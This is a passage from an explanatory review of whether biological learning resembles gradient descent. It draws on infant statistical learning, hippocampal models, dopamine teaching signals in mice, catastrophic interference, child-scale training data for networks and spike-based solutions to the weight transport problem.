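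Later evidence is also divided. In *Transitional probabilities outweigh frequency of occurrence in statistical learning*, Endress (2024) applied the test to groups of shapes shown together on a screen and concluded that the links between shapes matter more than how often a combination has appeared. He also notes that people sometimes recognise sequences played backwards, which suggests that associations work in both directions. Storing words or predicting the next syllable would not obviously help people do this. In another experiment, people heard a continuous stream and then tried to recall its words. Although they preferred the words in a recognition test, 82% recalled none of them.

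By contrast, *New evidence for chunk-based models in word segmentation* describes a test in which people learn one artificial language and then another, with words from the first straddling the word boundaries of the second. People who have stored the first language's words should group the second language's syllables wrongly, whereas a learner that calculates the second language's transitions afresh should not. But a network that kept its weights from the first language would also begin with the wrong predictions, so interference between the languages doesn't by itself rule out learning by prediction.

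### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People may form both associations and memories of whole items, using different parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is best known for its role in remembering individual episodes. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews evidence that the hippocampus also extracts regularities quickly. These two jobs conflict because remembering two occasions separately requires distinct patterns of activity, while learning what the occasions have in common requires combining them.

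In C-HORSE, a model Schapiro and colleagues introduced in 2017, different pathways do the two jobs. The trisynaptic pathway, which passes through several areas of the hippocampus, learns quickly and gives similar experiences distinct patterns, so it can store individual episodes. The more direct monosynaptic pathway learns more gradually and lets the patterns overlap, so it can pick up what recurs across experiences. Both pathways can still learn within one experimental session, whereas the cortex learns categories over much longer periods.

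*EPS mid-career prize* explains why word learning might need to happen at more than one speed. In a word-recognition network that learns by gradual weight changes, many words share the same connections. Teaching it a new word quickly requires large changes, which can overwrite the words it learned earlier. People can learn aspects of a new word quickly without this loss, so a slow network alone can't fully explain how they learn words.

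Studies of patients with hippocampal damage test how much statistical learning depends on the hippocampus. *Cross-Situational Statistical Learning of New Words Despite Bilateral Hippocampal Damage* reports that people with severe amnesia could still learn what new words referred to by tracking which objects accompanied them across many scenes, though less efficiently than healthy people. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* notes that amnesia usually impairs category learning only partly. The hippocampus therefore seems to help with several kinds of statistical learning without being essential. Neither task involves transitions between syllables, so this is indirect evidence about how the infants learned.

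The division into pathways also limits what we can infer from the infant experiments about how vision is slowly tuned. If two minutes of listening mainly changes the hippocampus, while years of seeing mainly change the visual cortex, the brain might use different learning rules for the two.

C-HORSE also uses a kind of error signal, so it is not a clear alternative to learning from errors. According to *Object Feature Memory Is Distorted by Category Structure*, it learns by contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares a network's activity in two phases. In the first phase, the network produces its own guess, and in the second, it receives the correct pattern. Each connection changes in proportion to the product of its two units' activities in the second phase minus their product in the first. If the sending unit's activity is 1 in both phases and the receiving unit's rises from 0.3 to 1,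 the change is 0.7 times the learning rate. Each product is Hebbian, but the difference between them acts as an error signal, and in some networks it approximates the gradient.

### Why transitions do not identify the learning rule

Infants and networks that predict the next syllable both learn to distinguish likely transitions from unlikely ones. Many learning rules can produce this outcome, including simply counting syllable pairs, because the probabilities are a property of the stream. Endress cites Hebbian models that store no words but reproduce both people's choices and their brain responses.

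A very simple local rule shows how close the alternatives can be. Let w be the strength of the connection from syllable X to syllable Y. Each time X occurs, the connection changes by

Δw = η(y − w)

where y is 1 if Y comes next and 0 if it doesn't. The rule needs only the activity of the two units and the connection's own strength, and on average w settles at the transitional probability. With a learning rate of 0.1, 45 occurrences bring a connection within a word from 0 to 0.99, and one across a boundary to about 0.33 on average.

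Gradient descent on squared error would make the same updates in the infants' stream. Only one input unit is active at a time, so w is the network's whole prediction for Y, and y − w is the error in that prediction. Since the updates are identical at every step, no measurement of how the infants' knowledge grew could distinguish the two rules.

The two rules give different results when two cues occur together. Suppose a tone already predicts Y perfectly, and a light then starts to appear with it. Under gradient descent, the light's connection stays at zero because the tone leaves no error to correct. Psychologists call this blocking. The local rule doesn't depend on what the tone predicts, so it increases the light's connection to 1. An experimenter could look for blocking by adding a redundant cue to a stream of syllables that people had already learned.

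Blocking would be evidence that learning depends on a shared prediction error. It would not show that the brain passes errors back through several layers, as backpropagation does, because a single layer can produce blocking if all the connections to a unit receive that unit's error.

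## Learning curves, order and schedule

In simulations, the course of learning can help tell learning rules apart. Researchers have therefore also compared how children, mice and networks progress and how they respond to changes in training.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children often learn broad distinctions between kinds of things before finer ones. In experiments by the psychologists Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough, infants of 9 and 11 months treated toy animals and toy vehicles as different kinds of thing, but did not distinguish dogs from fish. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) explain this order using deep linear networks.

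Suppose a network receives the name of an item and has to produce the item's features. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one feature of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has acorns and the rose has petals.

Each item has three features. It shares two with the other item of its kind and one with each item of the other kind. These counts determine how strongly each distinction correlates with the features. For animals against plants, we add the counts within a kind and subtract those across kinds, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The strength is the square root of this sum, about 1.73. For what all four items have in common, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and for the canary against the salmon it is 3 − 2 = 1.

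A two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns stronger correlations faster. The table shows when each distinction reaches half its final strength, in arbitrary units of time, if every item appears equally often. The two-layer network starts with a strength of 0.001 for each distinction, and the one-layer network starts at zero.

| What the network learns | Strength of correlation | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
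|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The one-layer network learns everything at the same relative speed, because its speed depends only on the inputs and all items are equally common. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also notes that input-output correlations set the time course only when the network has a hidden layer. So in this example, the broad-to-fine order requires a hidden layer as well as suitable data.

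The two-layer network also makes a temporary mistake. After it learns that the canary is an animal, but before it learns which one, it gives the canary a mixture of both animals' features. Its output for "swims" rises to about 0.38 before falling to zero. Children make similar errors, such as saying that worms have bones.

The order of learning is a fairly weak test of the theory. Children usually say "dog" before "animal", probably in part because adults say "dog" much more often. A network can also learn the specific label first if that label is more common in its training, so the theory can accommodate either order. Broad-to-fine learning isn't unique to gradient descent. A procedure that extracted the strongest correlations one at a time would also separate animals from plants before it separated canaries from salmon.

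Networks don't need hand-picked features, which are very different from what a child hears. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* argues that a network can learn organised knowledge of meanings from speech addressed to children by predicting the next word, as Elman's network did with simple sentences.

### Children's eyesight and the linear network

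Benjamin and colleagues made a more quantitative comparison, between children's visual acuity and that of the linear network they had trained to reproduce patches of photographs. The children's acuity, meaning the finest pattern of stripes they could see, came from a 1982 study by Mayer and Dobson with 4 to 10 children at each age. Benjamin and colleagues defined the network's acuity as the highest spatial frequency whose simulated threshold was below a fixed cutoff. Acuity rose almost linearly with training in the network and linearly with age in the children.

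Any two rising straight lines can be made to match by choosing the scales, and there is no established number of training steps per year of childhood. The lines therefore agree only in being straight, and even that may depend on details of the simulation. In natural images, variance falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so stripes twice as fine have about a quarter of the variance. An idealised one-layer network would take four times as long to learn them, so its acuity would grow with the square root of training time. The simulated curve may have looked straighter than that because of the small patches, the choice of cutoff and the length of training.

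Children's eyes also change as they grow, while the network's input stays the same. Benjamin and colleagues cite evidence that much of the improvement happens beyond the retina. Like the cataract studies, this evidence supports the view that the improvement comes from learning. A stronger test would use acuity to set the number of training steps per year, then use that conversion to predict how children's orientation thresholds improve.

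The group also compared the shapes of learning curves over hours and days. In a 1997 experiment, people learned to detect the orientation of a line while a masking pattern made it harder to see. When the task was difficult enough, improvement began late and followed an S-shaped curve, as it does in a deep linear network. But growth is S-shaped whenever it is proportional both to the amount already present and to the amount remaining, as the spread of an infection through a population can be.

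Averaging across people can also distort the shape of a learning curve. If ten people each jump from 50% to 90% correct, one per day over ten days, their average climbs by 4 percentage points a day and looks gradual. Studies that track each person's curve separately avoid this problem.

### How individual mice learn to choose

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice on one task from the first day until they were experts. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of water. On some trials no patch appeared, and the mouse received water at random. Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

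At first, the mice ignored the patch, and many developed a preference for one side. This preference predicted what they did weeks later. A mouse that had favoured the right tended to learn to turn right when it saw a patch there, and to turn left otherwise. It never learned to use the left patch, but it could still be accurate, because when there was no patch on the right, there was usually one on the left. Other mice learned to use both patches.

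The researchers also measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps link what an animal senses with what it does. Dopamine initially rose when water arrived. As the mice improved, it rose in response to the patches they had learned to use and rose less for the water that followed. It barely responded to patches they didn't use, even when the mice were equally accurate with both.

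The group tested whether dopamine caused the learning by using light to suppress its release in this region in five mice throughout training. The mice's accuracy stayed near 50%. In another experiment, the group triggered dopamine release after wrong choices by trained mice that used only one patch. This lowered accuracy for that patch but not for the other. Giving the mice water after wrong choices had a broader effect and lowered accuracy most for the patch they did not use. The dopamine signal therefore seems to change a particular set of associations, unlike an ordinary reward.

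### A deep network with several error signals

Liebana and colleagues reproduced these results with a small network with two layers of weights. Two inputs indicated whether there was a patch on the left or on the right, and a third was always on. The outputs were the predicted rewards for turning left and turning right. The network learned from reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it received and the reward it predicted.

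The first layer learned from the total error, while the second layer used separate errors for the patches and for the constant input. Suppose the right patch contributes 0.6 to the predicted reward for turning right, the constant input contributes 0.3, and the reward is 1. The total error is 0.1, but the patch error, calculated from the patch's contribution alone, is 0.4, and the error for the constant input alone is 0.7. In the model, the dopamine response to water corresponds to the patch error, so it remains strong when the mouse has chosen correctly without using the patch.

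The model developed early preferences and later one-sided strategies much like those of the mice. It passed close to several saddle points, where learning slows. A network that had come to favour the right usually then approached a saddle point where it used only the right patch. This explains how small early differences could have lasting effects. A version with one layer of adjustable weights had no such saddle point. It learned to use both patches and skipped the initial plateau near 50%.

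These results are good evidence for depth, at least among the models compared, but weaker evidence about gradient descent. All the main versions followed gradients, so the comparison tested how many layers and which errors the learner needed, not whether it needed gradients. A deep network with one total error also reproduced the animals' behaviour, except in the experiments that triggered dopamine or gave extra water. Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that other learning rules might explain some of their data.

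The match also depended on the wiring. A network with connections between all its units could not reproduce the results, but a network with full connections only among the units for the patches could. When the researchers allowed negative weights in the second network, it developed only balanced strategies. The model gives a detailed account of how these mice could have learned, but part of its success comes from assumptions about how the brain separates its inputs.

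### Simple tasks before complex ones

Liebana and colleagues kept the task the same throughout. Jack Bowler, Jim Heys and colleagues at the University of Utah examined what happens when the training changes, in a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. According to University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026), the researchers gave neural networks a version of a task they had developed for mice. The learner receives two stimuli in a row, which were smells for the mice, and should respond only if their durations differ.

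Both networks and mice did better on a complex task if they had learned a simpler one first. Badly structured early training led both to make particular, predictable errors. The trained networks' activity also resembled that of neurons in a brain area important for learning.

Such errors could arise from the training schedule. Suppose a learner begins with only two sequences, short–long, which requires a response, and short–short, which does not. It can get both right by responding whenever the second stimulus is long, without comparing the durations. When the full task begins, it will respond wrongly to long–long and fail to respond to long–short.

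Networks trained by gradient descent are prone to this because each new task starts from the weights learned on the previous one. But an animal choosing among simple rules by trial and error could also get stuck on a rule that had worked before. The Utah findings therefore show that learners respond similarly to a schedule, but do not establish what changes their connections.

### A circuit model with the same erratic progress

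MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* describes a model that closely matched animals but had a different starting point. Anand Pathak, Richard Granger and colleagues at Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University built it from small circuits of simulated neurons. In the model's cortex, for example, excitatory neurons compete by activating inhibitory neurons that silence their rivals. The model also has a striatum, a brainstem and a group of cells that release the chemical acetylcholine.

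The task was to sort patterns of dots into two categories. Early in learning, bursts of acetylcholine made the model's choices more variable, so it tried different responses to the same pattern. As it learned, connections strengthened and suppressed these bursts, and its choices became more consistent. The researchers had not fitted the model to any animal data, yet it learned with almost the same uneven progress as the animals. Its cortex and striatum also became more synchronised, as the animals' did.

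The activity of about 20% of the model's neurons predicted errors. The researchers first took this for a quirk of the model, but then found similar neurons in recordings they had already made from animals. Finding an effect that nobody had looked for supports a model more strongly than reproducing a known learning curve.

This result weakens any argument that infers gradient descent from matching learning curves, because competition between neurons and a gradual decline in exploration can also make progress uneven. It doesn't rule out gradient descent. MIT News describes connections growing stronger but doesn't give the rule that strengthened them, and a reward-based rule could approximate a gradient even in a biologically detailed circuit.

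Another weakness of learning curves is that they record performance, which can lag behind knowledge. OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University used the activity of individual neurons to identify the moment when mice learned a new skill. Their results support earlier evidence that animals learn quickly and then make some errors on purpose, to test the limits of what they know. The mice in Liebana and colleagues' study also showed signs of hidden knowledge, because they began to respond faster when a patch was present while their choices were still no better than chance. Animals can therefore learn a good deal while their accuracy stays flat, so a model should have to match reaction times and neural activity as well as accuracy.

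### Learning one task after another

Networks and people differ most clearly when they learn tasks one after another. Standard networks often lose the ability to perform an earlier task when they train on a new one, a problem McCloskey and Cohen called catastrophic interference in 1989.

A network with three weights shows why training on a second task can worsen performance on the first. Input A switches on the first and second input units, and the correct output is 1. Input B switches on the first and third, and the correct output is −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent on A alone gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training on B alone then changes them to −0.25, 0.5 and −0.75. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.25 because both tasks use the first weight.

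When the two tasks are mixed, the weights settle at 0, 1 and −1, which give the right answer for both. Repeating the blocks helps too, though more slowly. After a second block of A and a second block of B, the output for A is about 0.81.

People can learn two tasks better by practising them in separate blocks than by mixing them. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues asked people to sort pictures of trees by one of two rules, depending on the context. Some people practised one rule for a long stretch before switching to the other, while others switched between them at random. Those who had trained in blocks did better on a final test that mixed the rules. Standard deep networks forgot the first rule under the same blocked training.

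The people's errors suggested that training in blocks had helped them keep the two rules separate. People also started with a lifetime of visual experience, whereas the networks had to learn about trees and rules together. A network forgot less when Flesch and colleagues first let it learn the structure of the tree images without labels, so some of the difference between people and networks came from prior knowledge.

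Later work by the same group made a network behave more like people while still using gradient descent. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* (2023), the signal for each task lingered after the task had changed. When the tasks alternated randomly, the network received a mixture of both signals and tended to confuse the rules. A Hebbian step also strengthened the connections from each task signal to the units useful for that task. This let the network use separate units for the two rules, so training on one no longer disturbed the other.

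In the three-weight example, the same remedy would switch off the shared first unit. Task A would then use only the second weight and task B only the third, so learning one task could not overwrite the other. Forgetting under blocked training is evidence against plain gradient descent on shared weights as a full account of human learning, but not against gradient descent combined with a mechanism that protects older knowledge. The brain may have several such mechanisms, including fast storage in the hippocampus, which could let the cortex learn more slowly.

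People do not always learn better when examples come in blocks. In other experiments, they learned to recognise painters' styles better when the paintings of different artists alternated, perhaps because alternation draws attention to the differences between styles. Blocks probably help when the main difficulty is keeping two rules apart, but not when it is finding what distinguishes similar categories.

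### How much practice an animal needs

How much experience an animal needs to learn a task depends heavily on how the experimenter trains it, although animals are usually thought to need far less than networks. The mice that took 3,376 trials to learn to turn a wheel were rewarded with small drops of water. Infobae's *Cómo la dopamina y las grandes recompensas aceleran el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that mice at the Janelia Research Campus learned new tasks in a single day when the rewards were large, some after fewer than ten rewards. Standard methods often take hundreds or thousands of repetitions.

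Large rewards produced stronger and longer dopamine responses. Artificially prolonging the response to small rewards also made the mice learn faster, which suggests that dopamine was part of the cause. The mice also differed less in how quickly they learned. Some of the variety in laboratory learning curves may therefore reflect weak motivation. However, Liebana and colleagues studied differences in strategy, which could persist even if all the mice learned quickly.

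Network depth may help explain the effect of reward size. In a one-layer network that predicts rewards, each step closes the same fraction of the gap whether the reward is 1 or 10. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, a larger reward strengthens the correlation between input and reward, so the prediction grows faster in relative terms. If the prediction starts at 0.001, it takes 3.5 units of time to reach half its final value for a reward of 1 and about 0.46 for a reward of 10. This result comes from a very simple model, and larger rewards also kept the Janelia mice engaged for longer, so depth can be at most part of the explanation.

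The time between rewards also affects learning. Technology Networks' *Learning Is Less "Practice Makes Perfect" and More "Timing Is Everything"* describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which mice learned that a sound predicted sugar water. One group had trials 30 to 60 seconds apart, and a second group had trials at least five to ten minutes apart. Over the same total time, the second group learned as much as the first, which had 20 times more trials.

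An error-correcting rule can imitate this if its learning rate increases with the time since the last reward, which ordinary gradient descent does not track. For example, a hundred steps that each remove 2% of the remaining error leave 13% of the original error, while five steps that each remove 40% leave 8%.

Another result is harder for a simple error-correcting rule to explain. The researchers played the sound every 60 seconds but gave sugar water only 10% of the time. Under such a rule, each unrewarded sound should have weakened the association, yet dopamine began to respond to the sound after far fewer rewards than when a reward followed every sound. The long wait between rewards seemed to be the reason. A rule that learns more from rarer rewards could produce this result, but it would have to do more than reduce the prediction error by a fixed fraction each time.

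Some changes in the brain may require only one experience. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that can link events over longer periods than the Hebbian principle allows. A single large step of gradient descent could also change a network greatly, but it would usually overwrite older knowledge.

### Child-sized data for networks

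The gap in data looks largest for language. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 150,000 times as many. But the models also had to learn programming, many languages and many facts that no child knows, so the ratio overstates how much text they need to learn grammar.

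The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for training language models on no more than 100 million words, tests this more fairly. In its first edition, in 2023, the best entries did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. These tests focused on grammar and basic language understanding, so the result doesn't extend to everything large models can do. Many entries were also trained on the same text dozens of times or more, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 edition therefore limited training to ten passes through the text.

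Networks can also learn some links between words and objects from one child's experience. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video, about 1% of a child's waking life, from a camera he wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match video frames with the words that people said at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 66.7%.

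Those pictures came from the same child's videos, and the network did worse on objects photographed in other settings. Orhan and Lake (2024) tested broader visual skills in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. Their best networks, trained without labels on up to 200 hours of one child's video, averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet.

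The gap has therefore narrowed most for grammar and for recognising familiar objects. Large language models have also narrowed it because, once trained, they can often use a new word or follow a new rule from a few examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. This ability depends on prior training on an enormous amount of text, so it makes later learning fast without making the whole process data-efficient.

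Total data is also hard to compare fairly. A child hears far less language than a large model is trained on, but can ask questions, handle objects and see what adults are looking at. Children also start with brain structure that evolved, whereas the head-camera networks started with random weights. If a child needs fewer examples, the reason could be the learning rule, the richness of each experience or this inherited structure, and counting words or hours of video cannot separate these explanations.

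## Whether the cortex computes gradients

Learning curves record performance, so they reveal only indirectly what changes a synapse. A more direct approach is to look for the error signals themselves. Most of this work concerns the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Researchers who suggest that the cortex learns by gradient descent could mean any of three things:

- Changes at its synapses lower some error.
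- Those changes closely follow the gradient of the error.
- The cortex computes that gradient by backpropagation, or by a biological version of it.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it. A brain that ran backpropagation would follow a gradient, and a brain that followed a gradient would lower an error, but neither inference works in reverse.

### Lowering an error proves little

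Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient of its error is (3, 4). The error falls fastest in the opposite direction, (−3, −4). A learner that changes only the first weight moves in the direction (−1, 0). The cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.6, so the learner moves partly along the negative gradient even though it ignores the second weight.

The same is true of any small change that reduces the error. If g is the gradient and Δ is a small change in the weights, the error changes by approximately g·Δ, which is each weight's slope times its change, summed over all the weights. When this sum is negative, the angle between Δ and the negative gradient is less than 90 degrees. Gradual improvement at a task is therefore enough to establish the weak claim.

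*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to define a broad family of systems whose changes never raise some "energy". Gradient descent belongs to this family, as do systems that first multiply the gradient by a matrix. A matrix that keeps the first slope and deletes the second would turn (−3, −4) into (−3, 0), so in this loose sense even the learner that ignores one weight performs a kind of gradient descent. Freedom to choose the error makes the claim looser still, since Hebb's rule also climbs the gradient of a neuron's output variance.

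The weak claim differs from the middle one in how efficiently the error must fall. For small steps of a given length, the improvement is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. If a million weights all have equally steep slopes, changing just one gives a cosine of 0.001, and the error falls a thousand times more slowly than it would along the gradient. García Fernández and colleagues describe one such method, coordinate search, which adjusts one parameter at a time and performs poorly when there are many parameters.

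Biological learning may work by random exploration instead of backpropagation. Noise in the brain would perturb its activity, and feedback would reinforce whatever helped. With a million weights, one random probe typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.001 with the gradient, but averaging a million probes, weighted by feedback, raises it to about 0.7. A brain could follow the gradient fairly closely this way, though it would need a lot of experience or some way to perturb fewer things.

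An experimenter would have to know what error the brain reduces and measure the changes at thousands of synapses to test the middle claim directly. In the robot simulation with e-prop, the designers could calculate the cosine of 0.99 because they had chosen the error and could read every weight. Nobody can do this in an animal, so researchers have instead argued about whether the cortex could run backpropagation and looked for the signals it would need.

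### Matching the feedback connections

The oldest objection is that backpropagation sends the error backward through the same weights used in the forward pass, but a synapse transmits in only one direction. A brain would need separate feedback connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, and a synapse has no direct access to the strength of another. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) traces this "weight transport problem" to a 1987 paper by Stephen Grossberg.

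The two-weight chain from the introduction shows what goes wrong when the feedback weight doesn't match the forward weight. The slope for the first weight was −8, which included the second weight, 1, as a factor. If the error returns through a feedback weight of 0.3, the estimated slope is −2.4, and the first weight still moves in the right direction but more slowly. With a feedback weight of −0.5, the estimate is +4, and the first weight moves in the wrong direction.

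One answer is that the feedback weights don't have to match the forward weights at the start. In feedback alignment, the feedback weights are random and fixed. The forward weights gradually align with them, and the errors sent back then become useful. This works in shallow networks but scales poorly to deep ones.

A group led by the University of Bern has proposed spike-based alignment learning, a way for synapses to achieve the match on their own (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025, *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*). The method relies on the timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. The University of Bern announced the work's publication in *Nature Communications* in September 2026 (*Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks*, 2026).

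Suppose neurons A and B excite each other, and the connection from A to B is the stronger one. Both also fire at random because of noise. When A fires, B tends to follow quickly. When B fires, A tends to follow after a longer delay. Each synapse can detect the spikes of both its neurons, so the timing gives it information about the strength of its partner. The rule reverses the usual Hebbian timing rule:

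- If the sending neuron fires first, the synapse weakens by η·exp(−Δt/τ).
- If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse strengthens by η·exp(−Δt/τ).

Here Δt is the gap between the spikes, η is the learning rate and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. Let τ be 10 milliseconds, and suppose B fires 2 milliseconds after A on one occasion and A fires 6 milliseconds after B on another. The synapse from A to B loses 0.82η the first time and gains 0.55η the second, a net loss of 0.27η. The synapse from B to A gains 0.27η. Over many repetitions, both synapses move to the average of their strengths. If only the feedback synapse follows the rule, its strength moves towards that of the forward synapse, which can still change as the network learns the task.

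The noise is essential. Without it, a weak synapse might never affect the timing enough to leave a trace.

In one test, Gierlich and colleagues trained a chain of two simulated neurons to imitate another chain. With fixed random feedback, about half the runs began with a feedback weight of the wrong sign, and learning often failed. With spike-based alignment, the feedback weight changed sign during training and the first weight then recovered. The final error was about as low as with exact copying.

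They also compared methods on three sets of small images, showing everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| How the network gets its feedback weights | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (backpropagation) | 83.8 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Spike-based alignment | 79.6 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
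| Equal updates with weight decay | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Estimating the effect of each spike | 78.7 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
| Fixed random weights | 69.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 |

Two of the other methods also learn to match the weights. One gives the forward and feedback synapses the same update at each step and shrinks both by a fixed fraction. The identical updates don't change the difference between the two weights, so the decay steadily reduces it. With a decay of 1% per step, 37% of the initial mismatch remains after 100 steps. But this assumes that two separate synapses change identically, which is unlikely because biological synapses are variable.

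The other method comes from *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019). A neuron estimates how much its spikes affect other neurons by comparing times when its input was just strong enough to make it fire with times when the input fell just short. Gierlich and colleagues object that this requires each cell to store several extra quantities.

Part of the gap between spike-based alignment and backpropagation comes from the test, because only the last three of the network's five layers used learned feedback weights and the first two kept random ones. The test was also partly artificial in a way that favours the method, since a separate spiking network learned the feedback weights while a conventional network learned the forward weights by stochastic gradient descent.

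Alignment seems fast enough for a brain. Gierlich and colleagues estimate that it would take about 320 seconds, whereas seeing all 50,000 training images once, at a tenth of a second each, would take about 5,000 seconds. Accuracy could be more of a problem. When they used more realistic shapes for the electrical response to a spike, differences in the neurons' baseline firing distorted the match between the two weights, by less than 10% for short responses but by more for long ones. The weights still had the same sign, and other work suggests that matching signs matters most.

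Their result refutes the argument that local synapses could not solve the problem. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a 2024 study by the same group that had already reached this conclusion for neurons with continuous activity instead of spikes. Whether synapses in the cortex actually solve it is a separate question. An experimenter could test the Bern rule by strengthening one connection between two mutually connected neurons and checking whether the reverse connection grew stronger over the following hours.

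### Errors that arrive late or have a minus sign

A computer trains a network by running the input forward, storing every unit's activity, and then running the error backward. The cortex receives a continuous stream of input, so by the time an error reaches an early area, that area may already be responding to later input.

*On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) answers this objection with simulated networks in which signals and errors flow continuously. A synapse updates correctly when its input and the corresponding error overlap in time, and learning weakens in proportion as the overlap shrinks. If an input lasts 50 milliseconds and its error arrives 20 milliseconds late, they overlap for 30 milliseconds and learning is 60% as strong as with no delay. If every layer adds 20 milliseconds, the error three layers down is 60 milliseconds late and arrives after the input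 has ended.

Longer inputs help, and people usually look at one spot for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Learning was robust when the synapses changed over periods 10 to 100 times as long as the input, or half a second to five seconds for a 50-millisecond input. The phases are therefore convenient for computers but not strictly required, at least when the input stays constant for long enough. The Bernstein Network's *From brains to AI* (2026) reports a related theory for patterns that change over time, such as speech and music. That theory also relies on local signals available in real time.

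Another difficulty is that an error can be negative, calling for less activity rather than more, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. In *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation*, Wang, Zhangyanxun and colleagues (2026) consider it unresolved how spikes could represent negative values.

However, a difference between two positive quantities can be negative, and pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, may be structured to compute such a difference. Their inputs from earlier areas mostly arrive near the cell body (on the basal dendrites), while feedback from later areas mostly arrives on the distant branches of a long apical dendrite. *Local processors*, a 2026 review, describes models in which the mismatch between the two drives learning. If the input near the cell body is 10 units and the feedback is 12, the error is +2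 and the active synapses strengthen. If the feedback is 7, the error is −3 and they weaken. This arrangement also needs no separate phases, because the input and the teaching signal are present in different parts of the cell at the same time.

A neuron could also compare its activity at two moments, signaling a positive error by firing faster than before and a negative one by firing more slowly. Researchers have looked for evidence of both kinds of comparison.

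### Opposite signals in the dendrites of mice

A teaching signal is hard to recognise unless we know what a neuron should do. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by choosing what the neurons should do. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

Researchers chose two intermingled groups of four or five pyramidal neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. A computer subtracted the second group's average activity from the first's and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. When the pattern reached a target angle, the mouse received a sugary reward. More activity in the first group therefore reduced the error, while more in the second increased it. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the mice learned the task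 within a week. They did so mainly by quietening the second group, while the first stayed about as active as before.

A broadcast signal such as dopamine would reach both groups in the same form, whereas backpropagation would send them opposite signals because they had opposite effects on the error. Francioni and colleagues looked for this difference in the apical dendrites, using a protein that glows when a cell is active.

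Activity in a dendrite closely follows activity in its cell body, so the researchers first removed the shared part. For each neuron, they fitted a line predicting the size of each dendritic event from the size of the same event in the cell body, then measured how far each one fell above or below the line. If the line predicts 8 and the dendrite reaches 11, the dendrite has amplified the event by 3.

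In the first group, dendrites amplified events more when the error was falling than when it was rising, and in the second group the reverse was true. All six mice showed this pattern. A classifier using the pattern of amplification across neurons distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy and predicted success before the outcome with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

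The signals could have been a by-product. Activity in the first group lowers the error by design, so strong input to those neurons could coincide with a falling error without teaching them anything. Francioni and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error rose and while it fell, and the opposite signals remained.

In other mice, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress activity in the apical dendrites. This removed the opposite signals and disrupted learning. The result is good evidence that learning the task depends on these dendrites, but the suppression may also have disrupted the dendrites' other functions. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the activity they measured serves immediate computation rather than changing synapses.

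The experiment makes it less likely that the cortex relies on a broadcast reward signal alone. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation, partly because the dendritic signals tracked how fast the error was changing, not how large it was. An error that falls from 40 degrees to 30 would give the same signal as one that falls from 20 to 10 in the same time, whereas in classical backpropagation the signal depends on the error itself.

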